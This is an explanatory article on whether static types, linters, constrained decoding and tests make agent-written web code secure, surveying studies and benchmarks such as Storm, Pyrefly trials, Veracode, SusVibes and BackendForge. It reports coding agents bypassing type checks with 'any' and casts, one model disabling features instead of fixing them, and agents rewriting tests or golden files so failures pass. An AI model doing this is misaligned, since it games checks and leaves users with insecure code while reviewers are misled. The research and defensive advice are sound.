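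| Disco (video meetings) | 859 | 32 | 43 | 120 s |

In the first three, that comes to one line of annotation for every 19 lines of code. The checker verifies the annotations too, so a mistake in one can't cause a leak. Programmers usually check one handler at a time, which takes a few seconds. The team had built Voltron over several person-months without writing down any access rules, then added and verified them in less than two days.

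Storm can't express access rules that depend on a row being absent. It can express "a technician may see a job if the job list assigns it to them", but not "any technician may see a job unless the customer has blocked them". One rule in the conference manager had this second form, and the team had to store the data differently. Handlers also have to follow a restricted style of Haskell, a language few web developers use. An earlier checker by Chlipala needs no annotations beyond the access rules, but Lehmann and colleagues point out that it requires a special programming language and misses some indirect leaks.

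Storm predates coding agents. An agent could do the tedious work of writing annotations, and a wrong annotation would only cause an error. But the models were trained on far less Haskell than JavaScript, and there is no published test of how well they use Storm.

### What a well-typed program can still get wrong

Even Storm proves only that the code obeys the rule somebody wrote. If the rule for addresses were `viewer.role == "customer"`, every handler would pass and every customer could read every address. Storm can't check the rule against what the company promised its customers. It does give reviewers a short text to check, though. Disco's access rules take up 32 lines, compared with 859 lines of server code.

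A type checker cannot check access rules in the database. Many projects use TypeScript types that Supabase generates from their database, but these types describe tables and columns. They are the same whether a table has a safe row-level security policy, the policy `using (true)` or no row-level security. The Lovable sites that exposed their users' data could all have passed a type check.

The guarantee also ends where data arrives from the network, since TypeScript removes the types before the program runs. This is particularly awkward for types that carry security facts. Consider a Next.js server action, which any browser can call:

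```ts
'use server';

type AdminUser = { id: number; role: 'admin' };

// Unsafe: the caller supplies its own proof
export async function deleteJob(admin: AdminUser, id: number) {
  await db.query('DELETE FROM jobs WHERE id = $1', [id]);
}
```

This function resembles the Rust handler, but its `AdminUser` comes from the browser, whereas Rocket creates one on the server. An attacker can send `{ id: 1, role: 'admin' }` and delete any job. The function has to look up the session itself.

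Run-time validation fills part of the gap. A programmer describes the expected form of the data once, and a library such as Zod checks incoming data against that description and supplies the matching TypeScript type. This confirms that the job number is a number, but not that the job belongs to the sender.

### Switching the checker off

TypeScript gives programmers several ways to overrule the checker. One is the type `any`, which turns off checking for a value and for most of what the program computes from it. Even a program that never mentions `any` can get it from a library. Express, for example, declares the body of a request as `any`, so `findJob(req.body.jobId, req.body.viewer)` compiles even if `findJob` requires a `LoggedInCustomer`. The safer alternative is `unknown`, which accepts any value but doesn't let code use it until the code has checked its type. The Milo Way recommends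 `unknown` because, in its author's experience, GitHub Copilot falls back on `any` when a type is unclear.

A cast, written with `as`, tells the checker to treat a value as a different type without converting or testing it. TypeScript rejects some implausible casts, but it accepts nearly all of them if the value is first cast to `unknown`. The line `const viewer = {} as unknown as LoggedInCustomer` gives an empty object the type `LoggedInCustomer`, even though no customer has logged in. Wang and colleagues show that the same technique bypasses Google's compiler checks. They consider this a negligible problem at Google because such code looks odd and reviewers would notice it.

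The shortest escape hatch is a single exclamation mark after a value. This non-null assertion promises that the value isn't missing. Breaking the promise usually crashes the request, but it can also expose data:

```ts
function jobsOf(customerId: number) {
  return prisma.job.findMany({ where: { customerId } });
}

jobsOf(session.userId);    // Rejected: userId may be undefined
jobsOf(session.userId!);   // Accepted
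```

In version 6, Prisma, a popular database library for TypeScript, ignores any condition whose value is `undefined` unless the project turns on a stricter setting. The one character that suppressed the type checker's error hid a real security problem, because if a visitor who isn't logged in reaches this code, Prisma drops the condition and returns every customer's jobs.

Comments such as `@ts-ignore` suppress any error on the next line. Python has similar ways to bypass type checks: the type `Any`, the function `cast` and the comment `# type: ignore`. Srinivasan and Bleaney list all three as ways around `LiteralString`, which they designed to stop honest mistakes. They concede that it can't stop a determined programmer. A coding agent falls between these two cases, because it may bypass the check deliberately, but to clear the error rather than to cause harm.

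A linter, a tool that searches source code for constructs a team has banned, can close most of these gaps. For TypeScript, the usual choice is ESLint with the typescript-eslint rules:

```js
rules: {
  '@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any': 'error',
  '@typescript-eslint/no-unsafe-argument': 'error',
  '@typescript-eslint/no-non-null-assertion': 'error',
  '@typescript-eslint/consistent-type-assertions':
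    ['error', { assertionStyle: 'never' }],
  '@typescript-eslint/ban-ts-comment': 'error',
}
```

`no-explicit-any` stops programmers from writing `any`, and `no-unsafe-argument` stops them from passing a function an `any` that came from a library, such as the request body. The fourth rule bans casts. Creating a value of a branded type requires a cast, so a team would exempt the one file that does this, much as Google exempts reviewed files.

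A comment beginning with `eslint-disable` turns an ESLint rule off, but the option `--no-inline-config` makes ESLint ignore such comments. An agent that can edit the project's settings could still delete the rules, so the check should also run somewhere the agent can't change, such as the server that accepts new code. Even if no rule bans `as unknown as`, a reviewer can search the code for it.

### Building security in or checking with more AI

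Many companies now use AI to check code that AI has written. Livshits argued in February 2026 that this can't produce secure software. He describes a situation in which language models are increasingly used to write the code, check it and attack it. The vulnerabilities that matter most tend to be rare and to appear only when many conditions are met. A large program has far more possible paths than any checker can explore, so an AI attacker that finds nothing may just have missed a vulnerable path. A real attacker can concentrate on one target for as long as necessary, perhaps with a better model, and next year's models may break code that withstands today's.

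Livshits would rather restrict what the model can write through constrained decoding, in which software blocks the model's next word if it would break a fixed rule. He wants hard rules that, for instance, insert a bounds check before each access to a list or sanitize every string that goes into a page. This is difficult with most language models because they write from left to right, and a half-finished program that hasn't sanitized its input might still do so later. He therefore favours diffusion models, which draft the whole program and then refine it. He expects most corrections to be small, since many security fixes change only a line or two.

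His proposal is similar to the types above, and the two could work together. *Position Paper* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) describes an existing form of constrained decoding that permits only code with correct types. If the database library also required a `LiteralString`, and the constraint ruled out casts and `Any`, a model working under that constraint couldn't write mistake A.

Livshits is less hopeful about methods that ask people to confirm what a program should do. One system he reviews, ARC, translates written policies into logic and checks statements against them. Its approvals were more than 99 percent reliable, but it approved only 15.6 percent of valid statements, so people would have to deal with the rest. He notes that vibe coders tend to accept every change without reading it.

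His paper contains no experiment, but Google's record supports him on injection, where rules built into the code achieved what years of testing and review had not. His argument is harder to apply to authorisation. Every program should sanitize text before putting it in a page, so one rule can serve them all, whereas who may read a repair job depends on the business. The missing ownership check in mistake B is a one-line fix, as he would expect, but no general rule requires it.

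The strongest argument for AI checkers is that a hard constraint can't enforce the unstated rules behind most of the vulnerabilities in the audit by Deng and colleagues. A language model can guess from a table of home addresses that customers shouldn't see each other's. Livshits himself accepts that such tools find unknown vulnerabilities in software that experts have already examined. In the Deng audit, two outside researchers checked 20 of the applications and found nothing that the AI auditors had missed. Livshits could answer that the researchers may not have looked in the right place either.

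An AI checker could propose the access rules, a person could approve them, and a type checker like Storm's could then enforce them in every handler, including those an agent adds later. The person would have to read only a few dozen lines. But if they approved a wrong rule without reading it, the type checker would enforce that rule in every handler.

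## Do static types make agent-written code safer in practice?

Storm and the `LoggedInCustomer` class protect data only because somebody designed their types around security. Most projects use types for simpler things, such as recording that a job has a numeric ID and a text title. People who recommend typed languages for coding agents usually mean these ordinary types. They may claim that types help agents finish more tasks, write code with fewer errors, or write code with fewer vulnerabilities. Each of these three claims needs its own evidence, since code with no type errors can still lack an ownership check.

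### Finishing more tasks

Pyrefly's developers, who make a Python type checker, tested the first claim by giving AI models programming tasks with and without a type checker (*Talk*, PyCon US, 2026). They used tests to decide whether each task was complete. In well-typed code, the success rate rose from about 80 to 84 percent with the checker, and the models generally took fewer steps and less time. In code with few type annotations, the checker made no meaningful difference.

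Poorly typed code produces many type errors unrelated to the task. The models responded to these by repairing imports, missing attributes and mismatched function signatures in neighbouring code instead of working on the bug.

However, the two results come from separate experiments, which differed in more than the quality of the types:

| | Well-typed code | Poorly typed code |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | MetaSWEBench, an internal collection | SWE-bench Verified, from open-source projects such as Django |
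| Type checker | Pyre | Pyrefly |
| Models | Claude Opus | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.3 |
| Effect on success rate | From about 80% to 84% | None that mattered |

Claude Opus may have made better use of the errors than the other models. The developers want to repeat the experiment on well-typed open-source code to find out. They don't say how many tasks the internal collection contains, and even with 500 independent attempts on each side, a four-point gap could be due to chance.

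The experiment measured only the effect of the checker's messages, not the full effect of having types. The models without a checker were given the same annotated code, and annotations show what types of arguments a function takes even if nothing enforces them. Models working on code with no annotations might do worse than either group.

### When to show an agent its type errors

The Pyrefly team reported that how models received type errors mattered at least as much as the errors themselves. Models generally ignored the type checker when running it was optional, so the team's harness ran it for them. The best results came from checking after every edit and giving the model the errors as a separate step in the conversation. When the checker ran only once, at the end of the task, the models never went back to fix anything. Reporting zero errors was also useful, because models otherwise kept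 rechecking earlier work.

Models also responded differently to errors. Claude fixed any it saw, including irrelevant ones, while GPT Codex focused on the task and the harness had to prompt it to address type errors.

Programmers who use agents disagree about how much static types help. Edward Yang's *Use Static Types*, from AI Blindspots, argues that quick prototyping, the main attraction of untyped languages, matters less now that a model can write the repetitive parts. Yang wants the agent to see type errors after its changes, so that it can find the other files that need updating. He also recommends strict settings for Python and TypeScript, where types are optional. He writes that Rust should suit agents in principle, but that models are worse at it.

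Armin Ronacher, who created Flask and likes both Rust and TypeScript, was more doubtful in August 2025. In *In Support Of Shitty Types*, he reports that agents did worse in his tests when type checking was part of their work. They got the code running first, discovered the type errors late, and filled much of their context (the text a model can consider at once) with attempts to fix them. Checking after every edit used up even more context. Complicated types caused the most trouble. When he showed models the type declarations of TanStack Router, a library for web pages, they guessed at the meaning, sometimes badly. He had better experiences with Go, which has simple types that its compiler enforces.

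Ronacher and the Pyrefly team agree that a single late check works badly and that confusing errors can mislead an agent. The Pyrefly team has stronger evidence on checking after every edit, because it measured success rates, while Ronacher described informal trials with models from 2025. But the team also built its harness around the type checker and considered which errors to show, so a developer who just adds a type-checking command to an ordinary agent may get results closer to Ronacher's.

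*From LLMs to Agents in Programming* (2026), a study that gave models access to a compiler, provides some support for Ronacher's point about confusing errors. The compiler helped most when its messages identified the faulty line and explained the problem, and less when they were ambiguous.

### Reducing type errors

According to GitHub's *Why AI is pushing developers toward typed languages*, 94 percent of the compilation errors in AI-written code are type errors. That figure covers only programs that fail to compile, so it leaves out a program that compiles and shows customers each other's addresses. It therefore doesn't show that types would remove 94 percent of a project's failures, as the article asks readers to imagine.

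The figure comes from *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025), which tested open models on short TypeScript programs. The paper also introduced the form of constrained decoding that prevents such errors by permitting only code with correct types.

A language model writes code one token at a time, choosing each from a list of candidates with probabilities. Mündler and colleagues' software checks each choice before adding it to the program. Suppose `findByTitle` requires a string, `jobNumber` is a number, and the model has written `findByTitle(jobNumber`. If the model then chooses a closing bracket, it creates a type error that no later code can fix, so the software sets that token's probability to zero and the model chooses again. The software would accept `.toString()`, which turns the number into a string. It tracks the type of every variable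 and searches for operations that lead from the current type to the required one.

The method reduced compilation errors by more than half when models wrote new functions or translated existing ones. The number of programs that worked correctly rose by only 3.5 to 5.5 percent in relative terms, such as from 60 to 62 or 63 out of 100. Either most of the programs that newly compiled must have had other errors, or compilation errors were rare to begin with.

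The method needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models don't usually provide in full. It also needs a new implementation of the language's type rules, and its software covers only part of TypeScript. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) avoids both problems by using an ordinary compiler while the model is still writing.

Compilers normally reject unfinished programs, so their system first completes the program with placeholders. Suppose a model has written this much of a Rust function:

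```rust
fn invoice(hours: u32) -> String {
    let fee: u32 = "30";
    let text = hours.
```

The system turns it into something like this:

```rust
fn invoice(hours: u32) -> String {
    let fee: u32 = "30";   // The compiler reports this line
    &hours;
    placeholder()
}
```

The placeholder fits any type, so it causes no error of its own. The compiler reports that `"30"` is text and `fee` must be a number. The system then stops the model, shows it the error next to its unfinished code, and lets it start again. Constrained decoding, in contrast, blocks a token without showing the model an error and can't revise earlier lines.

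Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues tested seven models on two kinds of Rust task: translating C programs, and writing small tools that use recently changed library functions. They compared no compiler feedback, feedback after the model had finished, and feedback during writing as well:

| | No feedback | Feedback afterwards | Feedback during writing too |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models and tasks: fails to compile | 65.9% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
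| Claude Opus 4.8, translation: fails to compile | 51.8% | 7.5% | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, translation: passes the tests | 32.0% | 61.0% | 62.3% |

Most of the improvement came from ordinary feedback after the code was written. Feedback while the model was still writing mainly helped some of the weaker models. For instance, the share of Kimi K2.7's translations that passed their tests rose from 39.9 to 53.9 percent. The earlier feedback also saved time on average, because models stopped building on a mistake. It reported errors a median of 3 lines after they occurred, compared with 89 lines for a check of the finished file.

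Many of Opus 4.8's mistakes also got past the compiler. With both kinds of feedback, more than 97 percent of its translations compiled, but about 35 percent compiled and then failed their tests. The researchers ran no attacks, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the programs were secure.

### What happens after the compiler stops complaining

In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) studied what goes wrong in generated programs and whether feedback repairs it. They collected 86,726 faulty solutions to 1,651 programming-contest problems, written by seven models in C, C++, Java and Rust. Of these, 52,669 didn't compile and 34,057 compiled but failed while running, for example by reading past the end of a list. GPT-4.1-mini sorted the errors into categories. On 600 examples that people had also sorted, it agreed with them 81 to 91 percent of the time, depending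 on the language and the kind of error.

Mismatched types made up about 43 percent of compilation errors in both Java and Rust. When a model received the error message and tried again, it usually removed the mismatch but rarely produced a correct program. The mismatch remained in 33.7 percent of cases. In another 58.5 percent, it disappeared but the program still failed its tests. Only 7.8 percent of the programs ended up fully correct.

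These percentages probably make current agents look worse than they are. Most of the models are small or old, and they got at most two more attempts. GPT-oss 120B, the most recent of the seven, produced 102 compilation errors in C++, compared with 2,486 for the worst model.

Counting errors can also make a strict language look worse than it is. Rust accounted for 23,416 of the failed compilations and Java for 6,996, partly because Rust's compiler rejects more. Numbers too large for their type caused 44 percent of Rust's run-time errors but about 5 percent of Java's. In the test setting, Rust stops the program when this happens, whereas Java carries on with a wrong number. A low error count may therefore mean the language didn't report the mistakes.

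Nogueira and colleagues left out untyped languages, where an undeclared variable causes an error only when the program reaches it. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) does compare typed and untyped code, in one company's project. It records how many of the agents' commits were fixes:

| Model | TypeScript | Python |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 20 of 48 (41.7%) | 46 of 95 (48.4%) |
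| GLM, on the company's own hardware | 50 of 79 (63.3%) | 198 of 228 (86.8%) |

Chance could explain the gap for Opus but not the one for GLM. A type checker would plausibly help most when a model makes many simple mistakes. The study's explanation is that TypeScript's compiler reports errors while the agent is still working, so the agent corrects them before committing the code. But the study counts only fixes made in a separate commit, so part of the difference lies in when the agent made its corrections. The TypeScript and Python parts of the project may also have involved different kinds of work.

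### How often agents switch the checker off

*Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) measures how often agents use `any`, the TypeScript type that bypasses type checking. The study covers 545 pull requests from agents and 269 from people that changed types in TypeScript code, selected from a public collection using text patterns and then GPT-4o.

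The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per request, nine times as often as the people (0.24). They also used more casts and non-null assertions (`!`).

The difference is statistically significant, but the effect size is small. Lee and colleagues report a Cohen's d of 0.32, so the gap between the two averages is about a third of the typical spread among requests. Since the gap is 1.92, the spread is about six uses of `any` per request. The agent average is only 2.16, so many agent requests probably added few or none, while some added a great many.

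The agents may also have had different tasks. Lee and colleagues counted uses per request, not per line, so an agent that makes larger changes will have a higher count even if it writes in the same style. The tools also differed, with GitHub Copilot removing more uses of `any` than it added and Cursor adding almost two and a half for each one it removed. All the requests date from 2025 or earlier, so newer agents may behave differently.

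Lee and colleagues conclude that agents put successful compilation ahead of sound types. Their counts fit that explanation, but they didn't examine why an agent chose `any` in each case or check whether it created a vulnerability. Using `any` for the `viewer` argument of `findJob` could put users' data at risk, though it seldom would in a function that draws a chart.

Projects accepted 45.8 percent of the agents' requests and only 25.3 percent of the people's, even though reviewers might be expected to object to `any`. Lee and colleagues warn that this gap, too, may reflect different tasks. Projects also rejected 42.6 percent of the agents' requests and just 2.6 percent of the people's. If the rest were still awaiting a decision, projects had accepted about 52 percent of the agents' decided requests and about 91 percent of the people's. The figures therefore don't show that reviewers are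 more lenient with agents.

### Vulnerabilities in typed and untyped languages

Ordinary types can prevent a vulnerability if the security check itself contains a type error. Suppose the repair company blocks customers who have abused the site, and an agent misspells the field that records this:

```js
if (user.isBlockd) return res.status(403).end();
```

Suppose the code that keeps blocked customers out of a page misspells the field of `user` that marks them as blocked. In JavaScript, the misspelled field has the value `undefined`, so the condition is never true and blocked customers can still get in. An agent that tests the page as a normal customer won't notice. TypeScript reports the misspelling, provided that `user` has a proper type. It is unknown how many real vulnerabilities arise this way.

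Veracode, which sells code scanners, publishes the most regular comparison of AI-written code in different languages. In its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), models complete 80 functions, five for each combination of four languages and four weaknesses. Each function can be written securely or insecurely. A comment states what it should do, but the prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode's own scanner then checks the code for the weakness.

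Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, gives the latest results by language, from October. He reports a single range for the three languages other than Java:

| Language | Type declarations | Secure, spring 2026 | Secure, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | Optional | 62% | 57–64% |
| C# | Built into the language | 58% | 57–64% |
| JavaScript | None | 57% | 57–64% |
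| Java | Built into the language | 29% | 31% |

C# scores the same as JavaScript on these weaknesses, and Java scores about half as much as either. If static types made a large difference, Java and C# should both score higher than JavaScript. Veracode suspects that Java scores low because models learned it from public code that predates modern security practices, which is plausible but untested.

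Whether the code is secure depends far more on the type of weakness than on the language. According to Vonk, 87.4 percent of the October answers used sound cryptography and 83.7 percent avoided SQL injection, but 18 percent avoided cross-site scripting and 12.6 percent avoided log injection, in which an attacker uses line breaks to add false entries to the application's log. Ordinary Java and C# types do little to prevent these last two mistakes, because they don't separate safe text from unsafe text the way Google's `SafeHtml` does.

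The exact scores have several limitations. Veracode tests raw models, according to its *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), whereas an agent could run the compiler and revise its answer. Each language has only 20 tasks, so one task changes a model's score for that language by five points. None of the four weaknesses involves authorisation, so the results don't cover missing ownership checks or unprotected routes.

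A scanner can also miss vulnerabilities, and may miss more in one language than in another. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) describes an earlier test of GitHub Copilot's code in which the scanner CodeQL found the weakness in 18.46 percent of samples and people found it in 73.84 percent. If Veracode's scanner recognises more unsafe patterns in Java than in JavaScript, that accounts for part of Java's worse result.

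The published averages are also inconsistent. In October, Veracode (2026) announced that the overall pass rate had risen to 62 percent, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73 percent. But Vonk calculated an average of 52.9 percent across the four languages and 50.4 percent across the four weaknesses. All three averages should be the same if each group has the same number of tasks, as in the spring method. Different weights or a different selection of models could explain the mismatch, but Veracode doesn't explain it. The number of models also grew from 11 in July to 18 in October, so part of the rise may come from the added models.

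Even the claim of a record is doubtful, because Veracode gives 68 percent as the previous high, while its infographic *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) puts the previous year's leader at 72 percent. Java has scored low in every edition this year, so that result is more dependable than any of these averages.

### The experiment that is missing

There appears to be no experiment from 2026 in which agents build the same web application with and without static types and researchers then attack both versions. *Detect–Repair–Verify for LLM-Generated Code* (2026) uses EduCollab, a benchmark of AI-written web applications with functional tests and exploit tests, but the applications are in PHP, JavaScript and Python, none of which requires type declarations. In BaxBench, exploits are run against Rust and Python versions of the same application, but the framework changes along with the language.

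A direct test could have one agent build the repair company's application in Express in three versions: plain JavaScript, TypeScript with ordinary types, and TypeScript with a `findJob` that accepts only a `LoggedInCustomer` and a database library that rejects queries built by pasting strings together. The agent would build each version many times, and the testers would run the same attacks against every build.

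Ordinary TypeScript would probably do little better than JavaScript on mistakes A, B and C, which all pass its checks. The security types should make A and B much harder to write by accident. The test would also show how often an agent uses a cast to bypass those types, which counts of `any` in pull requests can't show.

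## Do tests catch security mistakes, and does their speed matter?

A cast can stop TypeScript from reporting a missing ownership check, but it doesn't change what the server sends when a stranger asks for job 42. Automated tests run the application and examine its responses, so they can catch all three of the repair company's mistakes, but only if they include requests that the application should refuse.

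### Testing what the server must refuse

A typical functional suite for the repair company logs in as customer 1, creates a job, opens it and checks that the title appears. Another test logs in as the administrator and downloads the export. Both pass with mistakes B and C in the code, because both send requests that the application should accept. The first test runs every line of the job page's handler, so a coverage report would show 100 percent for the handler despite the missing check, because the report only covers whether tests have executed the lines that exist.

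The missing test for mistake B needs a second customer:

```ts
test("a customer cannot read a stranger's job", async () => {
  const job = await createJob({ customerId: 1, title: 'Broken boiler' });
  const owner = await logInAs(1);
  const stranger = await logInAs(2);

  const allowed = await owner.send('GET', `/jobs/${job.id}`);
  expect(allowed.text).toContain('Broken boiler');

  const refused = await stranger.send('GET', `/jobs/${job.id}`);
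  expect(refused.status).toBe(404);
  expect(refused.text).not.toContain('Broken boiler');
});
```

The project has to supply the helpers `createJob` and `logInAs`. With mistake B in place, customer 2 receives the job and the test fails. Adding `AND customer_id = $2` makes the query return no rows, and the handler then needs one more line to return a 404 in that case.

The same test should also check that the owner's request succeeds, because a page that refuses everyone would pass a check that other users are refused. The programmer Simon Willison relays a story from a team building a game. They asked GPT-6 Astra to apply the fixes from a security review, and everything stopped working because the model had disabled every affected feature, leaving a note to turn each one back on after the fixes.

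The exact status code matters too. If `logInAs` breaks, the server treats customer 2 as logged out and returns 401. A test that accepted any error would then pass even though the request never reached the ownership check.

This test covers only one way of reading one kind of record, so the routes that edit a job, delete it or print its invoice need their own tests. The deletion test should also check that the job still exists afterwards, because a faulty handler can delete another customer's job and then return a 404. If pages query a Supabase database directly, the test has to query it directly too, logged in as customer 2.

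### Testing every route

A refusal test for the export would catch mistake C, but a programmer who forgets to protect a route may well forget to test it. A route-list test doesn't depend on anyone's memory, because it gets the routes from the running application:

```ts
const rules: Record<string, string> = {
  'GET /login': 'anyone',
  'GET /jobs/search': 'customer',
  'GET /jobs/:id': 'customer',
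  'GET /admin/customers': 'admin',
};

test('every route has a permission rule', () => {
  const missing = listRoutes(app).filter(route => !(route in rules));
  expect(missing).toEqual([]);
});

for (const [route, who] of Object.entries(rules)) {
  if (who !== 'admin') continue;
  test(`${route} refuses an ordinary customer`, async () => {
    const [method, path] = route.split(' ');
    const customer = await logInAs(1);
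    const reply = await customer.send(method, path.replace(':id', '1'));
    expect(reply.status).toBe(403);
  });
}
```

The helper `listRoutes` lists the routes Express has registered, including those inside routers. The first test fails and reports `GET /admin/export`. An agent could make it pass by adding that route to the table with the rule `'admin'`, but that wouldn't change the server's behavior. The second test then requests the export as an ordinary customer, gets the whole job table instead of a 403, and fails until somebody adds the role check. A similar loop should send logged-out requests to every route marked `'customer'`.

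These tests would not find mistake B, because the rule `'customer'` doesn't specify which customer. They also accept wrong rules, so both pass if an agent marks the export `'anyone'`. A reviewer could catch that by reading the whole table, which takes a minute.

`listRoutes` can also miss pages that the framework doesn't record as routes, such as files that Express serves straight from a folder. *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* (Compagna, 2026) describes a real case in Home Assistant, an open-source program for controlling household devices. Home Assistant served its error log as a static file, and static files skipped the login check, so anyone on the network could read the log. A route-list test would have had to include static paths to catch this.

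### SusVibes: working code with a known hole

In BaxBench, attacks succeeded against many small applications that had passed their functional tests. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, measured how often this happens in established software. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks in which an agent adds a feature to an open-source Python project. The projects average 236,000 lines.

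Each task began with a code change in which people had fixed a vulnerability and added tests for it. The researchers went back to the version before the fix and had an agent remove the vulnerable feature. Another agent wrote a request for that feature without mentioning the vulnerability. The researchers kept a task only if the vulnerable code passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, and the fixed code passed both. On average, a task has 66.9 functional tests and 3.5 security tests.

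Claude Sonnet 4 in the SWE-agent harness did best, passing the functional tests in 57 percent of tasks but the security tests as well in only 11.8 percent. Nearly four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One was a Django function that checks passwords. If an account had no usable password, the agent's version returned immediately, whereas the secure version first does a dummy calculation that takes as long as a real check. Both versions give the right answer, but an attacker could time the agent's version to find out which usernames exist.

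Endor Labs has since run newer models on SusVibes. Its functional tests are available to the agent during the work, but Endor Labs hides the security tests. The first row below shows the original result, and the others come from Endor Labs:

| Model and harness | Works | Works and is secure | Secure share of working solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, SWE-agent | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
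| GPT-5.5, Cursor | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 73.7% | 32.4% | 44% |
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 82.1% | 34.1% | 42% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Code | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Code | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Security has improved a lot, but in more than half of all tasks the best models still either leave the security hole open or fail to produce working code. The rows are not perfectly comparable because Endor Labs uses an earlier set of 200 tasks and excludes those whose security tests require details that nobody could guess, leaving 179.

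The fixes are also public, and models remember some of them. Compagna's team therefore looks for solutions that an agent copied or recalled, and counts them as failures. Without that correction, Opus 5 would have scored 92.2 percent for working code and 46.4 percent for secure code. Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass* reports 63 such solutions for Fable 5.2, which was released in November 2026. Counting these as failures probably explains why Fable 5.2's functional score is so low. It also means the 57 percent in the last column comes from a different selection of tasks, so it isn't good evidence that Fable 5.2 writes safer code than Fable 5.1.

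Of Fable 5.1's 156 working solutions on SusVibes, 89 were exploitable. *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* (Haynes, 2026) concludes from these results that a team which accepts any change with passing tests is "flipping a coin". But SusVibes contains only features that a person once got wrong in a way the functional tests missed, so the figure applies to security-sensitive features, not to changes such as a button's colour. A developer can't always tell in advance which features are security-sensitive.

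The SusVibes security tests had another advantage, because people wrote them after somebody had found the flaw. One task concerns html-sanitizer, a library that removes scripts from HTML. The library used to convert unusual characters to ordinary ones after removing the scripts, so an attacker could spell `<script>` in full-width characters, which looked harmless until the conversion. A programmer who doesn't know this trick won't test for it. Mistakes B and C are easier to anticipate, because the company knows from the start that customers shouldn't read each other's jobs.

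### Adding the tests that were missing

BackendForge shows how much adding relatively few tests can change a result. GPT-5.5 passed 55.4 percent of the 56 tasks on the original 7,250 tests. Guo and colleagues then added 640 tests, an increase of 8.8 percent, and its score on the final set was 28.6 percent. About 30 percent of the new tests concerned authorisation. Claude Opus 4.7 fell further, from 58.9 to 17.9 percent. Part of the drop comes from strict scoring, in which a single failed test fails the whole task.

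One agent proposed the extra tests, with instructions to look for gaps such as one user reaching another's data. The researchers considered a proposed test only if their own reference application failed it. A second agent then rejected the test if the written specification didn't clearly require the behaviour it checked. A third agent repaired the reference application. The review removed 113 proposed tests, many of which relied on unwritten rules. A vibe-coded shop usually has no such specification, so somebody would have to write one first.

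Encore, a software company, had a similar experience with requirements unrelated to security. Its *Are TypeScript backend frameworks ready for AI agents?* (2026) describes how Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 built the same ordering system in Encore's own framework and four competitors. The system takes orders and payments, sends notifications and adds up the day's totals. All five versions passed all 31 tests. Encore's staff read the code only when the company was about to publish a post saying that the lighter frameworks were cheaper.

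In the four other frameworks, the agent had put the daily job on a timer inside the application. If a company runs three copies of the server, the job runs three times. The tests used only one copy, so they passed. The agent had also created the database tables at start-up, with no record of later changes to them. Encore drew up five checks for such problems and scored the same code again. It then repeated the experiment with suitable libraries already installed (run 2), and finally with the five checks added to the tests and the prompt (run 3):

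| Framework | Run 1: tests passed | Run 1: five checks | Run 2: tests passed | Run 3: five checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Express | 31 of 31 | 20% | 25 of 31 | 80% |
| Fastify | 31 of 31 | 20% | 26 of 31 | 100% |
| Hono | 31 of 31 | 20% | 28 of 31 | 60% |
| NestJS | 31 of 31 | 20% | 24 of 31 | 40% |
| Encore | 31 of 31 | 100% | 31 of 31 | 100% |

Installing the libraries made things worse, because the agent couldn't connect them properly. For example, in Express and Fastify it scheduled the daily job without first creating the queue that the new library required, and the server crashed on startup. The other frameworks improved only in run 3, when the agent had a test to pass.

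Encore chose the five checks after seeing the code, and each matches a feature of its own product. It gave its run 1 code full marks, although one check requires a retry policy that Encore says the agent added in run 3. The run 3 scores above come from a chart and conflict with a caption in which only Express failed a check. Run 3 had one attempt per framework, and the agent could keep trying for longer on the last task. The ranking is therefore weak evidence for choosing Encore. The first run is more convincing, because readers can see in the published code that 31 passing tests had missed the timer.

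### When the agent writes its own tests

If an agent leaves the ownership check out of the job page, it probably won't write a test for ownership either. It can even write a test that treats a mistake as correct behaviour. For example, a test that requests the export without logging in and expects status 200 passes while mistake C is present and fails once somebody fixes it.

A test can also miss mistake C if it calls `exportAllJobs` directly with a made-up administrator. The call bypasses Express, so the test gives the same result before and after the missing role check is added.

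*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Moran, 2026) found that only 49.6 percent of agents' pull requests that changed code also changed tests. The projects' existing tests ran 61.5 percent of the changed lines in Java and 27 percent in Python. When agents added or changed tests, coverage rose in 35.9 percent of the Java pull requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones.

People do not seem to do better than agents at testing. According to *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), pull requests with agent involvement add tests more often than those by people alone, and tests cover the changed code about equally well in both. All of these coverage figures count lines that a test has run, so a project could have full coverage without a single test that expects a request to be refused.

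An agent that can edit tests can make a failing test pass by changing the result it expects. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,259 changes in which agents tried to make software faster. Of the 472 that touched a test file, 25 percent modified existing test cases, another 19 percent both modified and added test cases, and only three changes removed any. Most of the test files that Codex modified were "golden files", which store a program's expected output, and Codex had regenerated them from the program's new output. This is normal after an intended change, but if a bug adds another user's jobs to a list, the regenerated file will record the leaked data as expected output and the test will pass.

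Deleting tests appears to be rare in submitted work. *Testing with Coding Agents* finds that agents modify and delete tests less often than people do, perhaps because it is harder to judge whether an old test still matters than to write a new one. But pull requests show only the end result, not whether an agent temporarily disabled a test while working.

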